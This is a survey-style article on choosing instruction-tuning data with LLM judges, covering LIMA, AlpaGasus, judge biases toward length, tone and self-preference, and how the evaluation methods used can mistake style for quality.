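# Selecting Instruction-Tuning Data with LLM Judges, and the Style Preferences This Imports

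## What data selection is and where a judge enters it

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model to answer requests. The pretrained model has already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large amount of text. It knows a lot but often fails to give a usable answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. Meta's pretrained model LLaMA-13B repeated one phrase about the money supply with small changes. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after instruction tuning, gave separate explanations for interest rates, inflation and employment.

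Each training example is a pair: an instruction $x$ and a response $y$. The model in training, here called the student, reads the instruction and then predicts the response token by token. Training lowers the average loss

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $p$ is the probability that the student gives to each token, given the instruction and the tokens before it. The instruction's own tokens add nothing to the sum. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) computed the loss on the response alone, and so did Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*.

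This formula does not separate what a response asserts from how it is worded, so choosing examples also means choosing a style. Every token counts equally, whether it belongs to a polite opening, a numbered list or the figure that answers the question. Style is probably easier to learn than facts, since the same habits recur across thousands of examples while a given fact may appear only once. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, noticed that their model's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because the model that wrote its training data gave short answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models on ChatGPT's answers and found that they acquired its confident, well-structured style but not its accuracy.

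### The pools

A pool is the full collection of examples a developer selects from, and its generator is the model or person that wrote the responses. Six public pools appear repeatedly in this literature.

Alpaca has 52,002 examples, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written seeds for less than $500. Dolly has 15,000 pairs written by more than 5,000 contributors at the software company Databricks, and is the only one of the six pools written by people. The 250,000 examples in *WizardLM* (2023) come from Evol-Instruct, a procedure in which ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's instructions over four rounds to make them harder or more unusual, then answered the rewritten instructions. LMSYS collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users post their conversations with ChatGPT. UltraChat, built by Ding and colleagues, has 1,468,352 dialogues in which one copy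 of ChatGPT played the user and another the assistant. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) has 63,967 instructions with 255,864 responses from 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

The pools differ a lot in style even before selection. Zheng and colleagues report an average response length of 65 tokens for Alpaca and 373 for their version of ShareGPT, and Cui and colleagues report 305 for UltraFeedback. A developer who merges Alpaca with ShareGPT and then applies a score that rises with length will tend to keep ShareGPT and discard Alpaca, regardless of how good the individual answers are. Some pools have also already been filtered. The *WizardLM* procedure discards a rewritten instruction if the response contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, on the assumption that ChatGPT struggled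 to answer the instruction.

### From pool to student

Researchers select data because a smaller set takes less time to train on and because pools contain bad examples. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) found incorrect and irrelevant responses in Alpaca and argued that these harm the student model.

The procedure is much the same across methods. A developer takes a pool $V$, computes a score $s(x,y)$ for every example, sets a cut-off $\tau$, and keeps the subset

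$$S = \{(x,y)\in V : s(x,y)\ge\tau\}.$$

Some methods set the size of $S$, say the top tenth of the pool, instead of setting the cut-off directly. The developer trains a student on $S$ and compares it with a student trained on the whole pool or with a random baseline, which is a student trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the pool. The random baseline is more informative because it separates the effect of choosing well from the effect of training on less data.

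People can read the examples and choose which to keep, as they did for the 1,000 examples in LIMA, or a formula can compute a score from a model's loss. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of the field, groups the measures by whether they assess an example's quality, its diversity relative to the others, or its importance for the student's performance. Judges mostly supply scores for quality.

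A judge is a language model that assesses text according to instructions it is given. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four forms the assessment can take: a score, a yes-or-no verdict, a choice between two texts, and a selection from several options. Data selection can involve a judge at two points. The filter judge scores the examples in the pool, usually one at a time, and its scores determine which ones the student is trained on. The evaluation judge grades the trained student's answers, often by comparing them with another model's.

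Filter judges are now routine, and they can be small. *ICLHerd* (2026) includes among established selection methods the practice of rating each example with a strong model and keeping the high scorers. The pipeline in *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a 3.8-billion-parameter judge to grade synthetic instruction-answer pairs on a 5-point scale and keeps those that score 4 or 5.

### Why a shared preference can pass for improvement

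Trouble starts when the filter judge and the evaluation judge prefer the same things for reasons unrelated to quality. A simplified model makes the mechanism plain. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is $q + b\ell$, where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $\ell$ is some feature of style such as length, and $b$ is the weight the judge gives to it. Filtering on this score raises the average $\ell$ of the subset, and may or may not raise the average $q$. The student picks up the style of what it was fed. If the evaluation judge has the same weight $b$, the gain it reports is

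$$\Delta q + b\,\Delta\ell,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the difference between this student and the one it is up against. With $b$ and $\Delta\ell$ both positive, the reported gain is positive even when $\Delta q$ is zero.

Comparing against a random baseline does not guard against this problem, because a random subset has the pool's ordinary style and loses for that reason. Using a different model for the evaluation helps only if that model gives the feature less weight. Human raters may not solve the problem either. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the designers of a popular judge-based test at first did not control for length and style because people showed similar biases on the same data.

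The same loop occurs in other fields. For years researchers used Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, both to clean training text and to grade the models they trained on it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) argues that this made the tool's errors "invisible at both ends". In information retrieval, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls the problem circularity and recommends measuring it by checking how much rankings change when people do the grading. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines a similar problem, in which the evaluation judge is related to the model that generated the data rather than to the judge that filtered it.

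Instruction tuning offers at least a suggestive case. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) notes that smaller companies often tune their own models on high-scoring responses. In its experiment, tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on a small number of such responses markedly raised its scores from a GPT-based judge on questions outside the training set. The model's answers may have become better or just closer to the judge's preferences, and the judge's scores alone don't show which.

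### How researchers measure a student

The most common evaluation in this literature is pairwise comparison, in which two students answer the same prompt and the evaluation judge decides which answer is better. The verdict can depend on the order in which the judge sees the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. Chen and colleagues count a prompt as a win for a student if it wins both times, or wins once and draws once. One win and one loss count as a tie, as do two draws.

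The results then go into a winning score:

$$\text{winning score} = \frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{number of test prompts}} + 1.$$

The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means parity. A student with 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses on 100 prompts scores 1.20. So does one with 20 wins, 80 ties and no losses, so the counts are useful too. The measure is still in use. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) applies it, with GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluation judge, to compare students trained on a tenth of a pool with a student trained on all of it.

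Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers without comparing them with another model's. It has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10, and the model's final score is the average over all 160 turns.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the test reports a win rate. Dubois and colleagues found that they could move this number simply by asking for longer or shorter answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% under a prompt for concision to 64.3% under a prompt for detail. Their length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

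$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \operatorname{logistic}\!\big(a + \phi\,\tanh(d) + c_x\big).$$

Here $a$ is the difference in ability between the model and the baseline, $d$ is the difference in length between their answers (in standard deviations), $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict, and $c_x$ is how the two models differ on instructions as hard as $x$. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, each further increase in the length difference has less effect. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives an estimate of the win rate at equal lengths. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the baseline model's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction covers only length, so if the judge also rewards a confident tone or a tidy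 layout, $a$ still includes that reward as if it were ability.

Tests with fixed answers do not need a judge. The best known is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has multiple-choice questions across 57 tasks, from elementary to professional level. These tests do not reward length or polish, but they are narrow. A multiple-choice test cannot measure whether a model writes a helpful letter.

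The two kinds of measure can disagree sharply. Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on different amounts of ShareGPT data and compared the results with Alpaca-7B, which starts from the same pretrained model.

| Student | Tokens of tuning data | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no tuning | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
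| Vicuna-7B, all of ShareGPT | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

A student trained on the 3,000 conversations scores about as well on MT-Bench as one trained on the whole pool, but almost ten points lower on MMLU. On MMLU it also scores below Alpaca-7B, which was trained on about the same amount of text. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers but adds little knowledge. They selected the data without a judge, by taking conversations with at least three turns by GPT-4 and keeping one from each of 3,000 clusters. The case is therefore not evidence about judge-based selection, but it shows how much the assessment of a small subset can depend on the choice of test.

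### The question

A filter judge's score is a proxy for how much an example would improve the student, which nobody observes directly. Correctness is an important part of that, though a correct answer may teach the student nothing new. However, *LASER* (2025) points out that quality scores for instruction data often ignore whether the solution to a maths or coding problem is right. Selection by a judge may favour certain kinds of answer over correct ones, and three such preferences are the main concern.

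Length preference is a judge's tendency to score a longer answer higher when its content is no better. Longer answers sometimes are better, so measuring this tendency requires a baseline. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges in several languages, subtracts the rate at which people prefer the longer answer from the rate at which a judge does.

A preference for tone is a tendency to score a confident, polished answer above a plainer one that is more accurate.

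Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers above others of equal quality, and family preference is the same tendency towards answers from related models. *PRIMEAPE* measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges, so that overrating shared by all the judges isn't counted as family preference.

These three preferences have to be tested separately because the properties they favor often occur together in real data pools. An answer by ChatGPT is likely to be longer than one by text-davinci-003, smoother in tone, and closer to what a ChatGPT judge would have written. If the judge keeps it, any of the three preferences could be the cause, or the answer could simply be better. Separating these explanations takes comparisons that change one property and hold the others fixed, such as the same content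 at two lengths, the same polish with and without an error, or equally good answers by different authors.

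## Choosing a small set by hand: LIMA

The best-known small instruction-tuning set was built without a filter judge. For *LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose or wrote 1,000 examples themselves and trained Meta's LLaMA-65B on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The name LIMA refers to both the dataset and the trained model.

### The 1,000 examples

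| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer sites. Zhou and colleagues dropped five niche sites, divided the rest into two groups by subject, and sampled 200 questions from each group, keeping the largest sites from dominating. Within each site they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. They also filtered answers by form, discarding those that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. From the remaining answers they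 removed links, images and all formatting except code blocks and lists.

The researchers sampled wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, by picking a category at random and then an article within it. They used the title as the instruction and the body as the response, changing the opening "This article" to "The following answer". They chose more carefully from Reddit because its users often vote for jokes, reading through the most popular WritingPrompts posts and selecting 150 stories and poems by hand. They also took one random example from each of 50 text-generation tasks in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, and edited some to match the style of their own answers. They wrote the last 200 responses themselves in a uniform assistant's tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of these partly or fully refuse a harmful request.

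Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept the style of the responses uniform while varying the instructions. But their rules also favored long responses. They excluded correct two-line answers from Stack Exchange, however many votes those answers had. The average response across all sources is about 685 tokens, roughly ten times Alpaca's average and nearly twice ShareGPT's, and wikiHow alone supplies more than half of the response text. Choosing by hand still introduces style preferences, though a written rule is easier to inspect than a judge's score.

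Zhou and colleagues also relied on their own taste to decide when to stop training. As training went on, the student's loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers rose, even though ChatGPT gave the student's output higher grades. The researchers therefore ignored the loss and chose a version of the student by checking its answers to 50 development prompts.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea behind the dataset is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the many formats it has already seen to use when it answers people. "Alignment" here covers both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. If alignment is largely about learning style, then one could "sufficiently tune a pretrained language model with a rather small set of examples".

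Zhou and colleagues did not define "sufficiently", and much of the later dispute comes from that. If the hypothesis is true, 1,000 examples should work well, but they could also work well because the test prompts mostly reward format, so good results alone don't confirm the hypothesis.

Two small experiments fit the hypothesis. The original student had seen no conversations in training, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In the other experiment, adding six examples with strict layouts was enough for the student to produce a marketing plan with the requested headings, although the training data contained no marketing plans. Both experiments mainly concern format, where the hypothesis is most plausible.

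### The preference study

The main test used 300 prompts, 230 written by the researchers and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and said which was significantly better, or that neither was. They preferred LIMA's answer or chose neither in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

Those figures count ties in LIMA's favour. *MetaAI*, a forum post critical of the paper, lists wins and losses separately, and the winning scores below are calculated from those.

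| Opponent | LIMA better (%) | Neither (%) | LIMA worse (%) | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 1.27 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 1.09 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 0.91 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 0.61 |

LIMA clearly beat Alpaca-65B, clearly lost to Claude and GPT-4, and was roughly level with the other two models, since a nine-point gap between wins and losses could be chance with 300 prompts. That is still a strong result for 1,000 examples. The comparison with Alpaca-65B is the most informative because both models started from LLaMA-65B and Alpaca-65B had 52 times as many examples. But Alpaca-65B's examples also had much shorter responses, so LIMA's win could be due to careful selection, longer responses, or both.

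Zhou and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4 as the evaluation judge and found a similar pattern. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. They also measured agreement between annotators on 50 comparisons, giving one point when two annotators chose the same label, half a point when only one called a tie, and nothing otherwise. Agreement was 82% between two crowd workers, 81% between a crowd worker and a researcher, and 78% between two researchers. GPT-4's agreement was 78% with crowd workers and 79% with researchers. Two annotators choosing among the three labels at random would score 56%, and with 50 comparisons each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The results suggest that GPT-4 could stand in for a human annotator here, but they don't show whether people and GPT-4 were both responding to the manner of the answers.

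The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to other answers. They rated 25 excellent, 19 as meeting the prompt's requirements and 6 as failures. Most of these prompts resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts that did not, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed, so LIMA did not depend heavily on having seen a similar format in training.

### The 7B experiments and their judge

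To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on different sets of examples. Most sets had 2,000 examples, because training a model of this size on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

To test diversity, LIMA compared filtered Stack Exchange data with wikiHow, where every instruction is a "how to" question. The model trained on Stack Exchange got significantly better grades, though the paper acknowledged that the two sources differ in other ways. To test quality, it compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and training on the filtered answers raised the grade by about half a point. To test quantity, it increased the filtered set up to 16-fold, and the grades stayed flat.

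The claim that quality matters therefore rests partly on a judge whose instructions tell it to reward style. A clear and complete answer that lacks detail gets a 3. The top grade requires "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", so even an excellent answer in plain paragraphs should get at most a 5. None of the six grade descriptions includes accuracy. The filters had removed short answers and first-person answers as well as low-scoring ones. Some of the half-point difference may reflect better content, but the experiment can't separate that from style because it changed both and the judge graded both.

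The diversity result is harder to explain by style alone. wikiHow's articles are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers and full of numbered steps, yet the model trained on them scored lower. If ChatGPT had rewarded only length and layout, the wikiHow model would probably have scored higher. The quantity result shows only that more data did not raise ChatGPT's grades.

### What benchmarks add

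The main complaint in *MetaAI* is that the paper contains no benchmark tests, and that people's preferences are a poor proxy for whether a model knows facts or writes working code. Some commenters defended human evaluation. One argued that test questions leak into training data and that many benchmarks are badly made, and another that alignment training is unlikely to change scores on tests such as MMLU. The second argument is doubtful, because Zheng and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score substantially by tuning it on ShareGPT.

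Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) soon ran the missing tests in *LIMIT*. They tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA and on two larger sets of 59,300 and 56,200 examples, made up mostly of short questions and conventional language tasks. On 34 benchmarks, the models tuned on LIMA beat the untuned models but trailed those tuned on the larger sets. But when GPT-4 judged answers to LIMA's own test prompts, it preferred the LIMA-tuned models to those tuned on a full larger set in about 55% of cases at 7B and 61% at 30B. It also preferred them on prompts drawn from one of the larger sets. Their answers tended to be longer and bulleted, although Jha and colleagues did not measure how much length contributed to the preference.

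LIMA's small size did not cause its weaker benchmark results. A 30B student trained on 1,000 random examples from the larger set matched one trained on all 56,200 on the benchmarks, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA student to the one trained on the random 1,000 79.5% of the time. Students trained on LIMA plus a small random subset of the larger set did well on both the benchmarks and GPT-4's comparisons.

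In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured both accuracy and a judge's preference on the same questions. They tuned Llama-3-8B once on LIMA and once on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given LIMA's comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time.

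These percentages put a lower limit on the judge's errors, provided that both measures used the same answers and the marking was accurate. The maths student must have been right and still lost on at least 30.9% of the problems (84.4 plus 46.5, minus 100). The LIMA student was right on at most 14.7%, so GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16% of the problems. The maths student wrote tersely and posed itself sub-questions, which probably counted against it. On questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate student, by 57% to 20%. So a preference judge can favour style over correctness by a wide margin, but it doesn't always.

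*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that tuning on LIMA improved accuracy only slightly and did not improve safety. Tuning Llama-2-7B on it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 3.7% to 5.8%, while Meta's chat version reached 23.0%. The share of truthful and informative answers on a test of common misconceptions rose from 34% to 42%, compared with 68% for the chat version. The average harmfulness score on dangerous requests rose from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for the chat version. Zhou and colleagues had reported safe responses to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but they used a larger model and a far smaller test.

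### Whether 1,000 examples are enough

Far fewer examples may be enough to teach a format. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors in maths answers levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to the full 7,500.

It is less clear whether the 1,000 examples need such careful selection. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. LIMA gave no substantial gain over random samples from Alpaca and UltraChat. In another test on three of the models, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000. These results support the claim that a small set can suffice, but weaken the case for choosing it by hand. However, most of the 12 benchmarks had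 fixed answers, and LIMA was designed for open-ended requests.

The strongest direct evidence that tuning is superficial comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They took answers written by tuned models and checked, token by token, what the untuned model would have written next. The two models had the same first choice in 77.7% of positions, and the largest differences were mostly in words such as "However" and "Thank". But this measure counts every token equally, and a single token can decide whether an answer is right. In a bakery problem from Chen, Perin and colleagues, the chat model gave the correct total of $694, while a version of the untuned model with only its final layer adjusted laid out the same steps but wrote $894.

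Lin and colleagues also showed that three well-styled examples in the prompt make an untuned model behave much like an assistant. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) that this method usually falls short of full tuning. Llama-3-8B scored 5.75 on MT-Bench when prompted this way, while Meta's tuned version scored 7.86. When they used the same high-quality examples for prompting and tuning, the two methods were almost equal on opening questions, but tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

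Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague "sufficiently" with a target score $\delta$. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a pretrained model $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

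Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training data or added weights. The hypothesis is then that many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so the experiments give upper limits. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. One of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. A smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. A little data can therefore improve a model a lot, but how much is enough depends on the model and the score required.

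Developers can also leave reasoning to a later stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that minimal tuning on answer format was enough to prepare a one-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning.

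## Scoring each example with a prompted judge: AlpaGasus and the choice of scale

Selecting examples by hand, as LIMA did, is slow for a pool of 52,000. For AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade every example in Alpaca, then trained LLaMA on the examples with the highest grades.

### The procedure

In the rating prompt, ChatGPT receives an instruction, any accompanying input (such as a passage to summarise) and the response, which it scores from 0 to 5 on one dimension that the developer specifies. Chen and colleagues chose accuracy because they thought it came closest to what people expect from a model's answers. The prompt does not define accuracy or describe what a 3 or a 5 means. It also puts the score before the explanation, and because a language model generates text in order, the explanation comes too late to affect the score.

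ChatGPT scored the examples in half-point steps. After looking at the distribution of scores, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off $\tau$ at 4.5, which kept 9,229 of the 52,002 examples, or 17.75%. A cut-off of 4.0 keeps about 39,000. No scores lie between 4.0 and 4.5, so roughly 30,000 examples, well over half the pool, must have scored exactly 4.0. A developer who wanted 20,000 examples would have to choose about 11,000 of those 30,000, which all have the same score.

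Chen and colleagues trained the student with Alpaca's script and settings. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes instead of 80, and the estimated cost fell from $27.31 to $4.78.

### What the student gained

GPT-4 compared the students on four sets of prompts: Koala (180), Vicuna (80), WizardLM (218) and Self-Instruct (252). The student trained on the filtered 9,229 examples beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on every set, at both 7B and 13B. It also clearly beat a student trained on the same number of randomly chosen Alpaca examples. About 6,000 examples drawn at random from the filtered set were enough to match all of Alpaca. With the looser cut-off of 4.0, the student beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on only two of the four sets.

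The prompt instructed GPT-4 to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", so a student could score higher simply by writing more detailed answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second prompt, taken from Zheng and colleagues, and AlpaGasus still won. That prompt instructs the judge to ignore length, but also to consider depth and level of detail.

People preferred AlpaGasus too. Three participants compared the 13B students on 160 prompts, and by majority vote AlpaGasus had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses, a winning score of 1.19. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. However, AlpaGasus was compared with the student trained on all of Alpaca, not one trained on a random subset, so training on less data could explain part of the gain.

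The tests with fixed answers do include a random baseline. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Student | MMLU | BBH | DROP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random 9k | 36.93 | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 |
| 7B, filtered 9k | 38.78 | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 |
| 7B, all 52k | 40.86 | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 |
| 13B, random 9k | 44.98 | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 |
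| 13B, filtered 9k | 46.12 | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 |
| 13B, all 52k | 47.89 | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 |

The student trained on the filtered set scores slightly higher than the one trained on the full pool on three tests, and about two points lower on MMLU, which depends most on knowledge. It beats the student trained on a random subset in all eight comparisons, but many of those leads are tiny. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, it solved one more problem at each model size. The MMLU leads of 1.85 and 1.14 points are less likely to be chance, since that test has about 14,000 questions, but they rest on a single random subset. Style does not affect scores on these tests, so they are better evidence that the filter found something useful than GPT-4's verdicts are.

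The faults ChatGPT detected may have been fairly simple. Some Alpaca responses contain only a note that no output is required, and ChatGPT scored two of these 2.0 and 2.5. Removing empty responses and obvious mistakes could produce small gains like these even if ChatGPT were poor at ranking the remaining examples.

### Other pools, judges and dimensions

Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on Dolly, the human-written pool. The 4.5 cut-off kept 2,996 of 15,000 examples, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting students to those trained on all of Dolly. On the fixed-answer tests, the filtered set again beat a random set of the same size every time. The largest gain over the full pool was on DROP at 13B, from 26.94 to 34.24, but the random subset reached 31.61, so most of that gain came from using less of Dolly.

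When Chen and colleagues had the judge score helpfulness instead of accuracy, the filter kept only about 2,000 Alpaca examples. The student trained on them still beat its random baseline on all four sets of prompts and the student trained on full Alpaca on three. With Anthropic's Claude-2 as the filter judge, a student trained on about 8,000 selected examples also beat the full-Alpaca student on three sets. Claude-2 gave only whole-number scores, and Chen and colleagues suggested that finer distinctions would need a longer scale than 0 to 5.

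AlpaGasus also used ChatGPT to grade and filter a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4, a stronger model. A student trained on the 13,721 examples that passed performed about as well as one trained on the full set, and better on two sets of prompts.

Direct scoring did worse than random selection in later tests for Deita, the method covered in the next section.

### What the filter removed

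Filtering changed the mix of subjects. Chen and colleagues found that 85 of the 718 examples mentioning Python, Java, C++ or C# survived. About 127 would have survived at the pool's average rate. On the WizardLM prompts, the 7B student showed no advantage in 7 of 29 skills, including code generation, and they attributed its weakness in coding to the loss of code examples. The judge scores each example separately, so the score doesn't account for how many similar examples remain.

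Chen and colleagues also printed some of ChatGPT's ratings with their explanations, which show that the "accuracy" score depended on much more than correctness. One Dolly response correctly defined a bicameral legislature as a legislative body with two separate chambers. ChatGPT's explanation described it as accurate but suggested adding more information or examples, and the response scored 4.0, below the cut-off. Another response listed seven crops grown in California, as the instruction required, but also scored 4.0 because it left out other crops. A list of non-alcoholic drinks from Alpaca scored 4.5 and was kept, although the explanation mentioned duplicates.

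These cases suggest that the judge preferred fuller answers, but it did not always penalise short ones. It gave "George Washington" a 5.0 as the name of the first US president, and it gave low scores to many of the longest answers in Alpaca.

ChatGPT also misread some responses. When the question was whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, the Alpaca response was "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT scored the response 2.0 and, in its explanation, faulted it for classifying the banana as an animal.

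### What a judge can check in a single answer

A judge that sees one response and no reference answer can check whether the response addresses the instruction, follows the requested format and is internally consistent. It can also redo a short calculation and compare a claim with what it learned in training. Otherwise, it has to rely mostly on how plausible the response looks.

How much this matters depends on whether the judge could have answered the question itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had analysts with finance degrees mark 1,200 model responses to maths, reasoning and business questions as correct or incorrect, then asked language models to do the same. They measured agreement corrected for chance, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on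 those it had got wrong. On the questions it had got wrong, agreement rose to 0.67 when GPT-4o was given a reference answer written by a person, but only to 0.24 when the reference answer was its own. These judges could reason before giving a verdict, which the AlpaGasus prompt did not allow.

Stronger models have not removed the problem. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, for which they could compute the truth from a database. Claude Opus 5.5 had an agreement of 0.982 when given the correct answer and 0.557 when it saw only the question and the response. Without the correct answer, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong responses and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, accepted 45.7% and 58.0% of the wrong responses.

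Those error rates show how well each model would work as a filter. Only 20.4% of all the responses were correct. About 62% of the responses that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted were correct, so a developer who kept them would have a much better set, though still one with many errors. Only about a quarter of the responses that each Qwen model accepted were correct, barely more than in the unfiltered pool. This is a severe test, since few instruction-tuning examples ask for statistics over thousands of laboratory records. But small models are attractive as filter judges because they are cheap, and here they did much worse than the larger model.

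A judge can't detect some errors without the source that the response drew on. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this careful reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When given the passages, one of which quoted a price per square foot, it flagged the error. On a larger collection of such cases, access to the source raised three judges' accuracy, averaged over good and bad items, from 56.5–58.7% to 77.5–79.5%. The AlpaGasus prompt includes an example's input, so ChatGPT could check a summary against its passage, but for an instruction with no input it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

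A judge asked to rate "correctness" may not measure it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three recent models rate explanations of why a request was denied. Asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings barely separated valid explanations, whose advice would get the request allowed, from invalid ones. The judges put a valid explanation above an invalid one 56% to 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Asked the more concrete question of whether changing the facts named would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna put the valid explanation higher 97% of the time.

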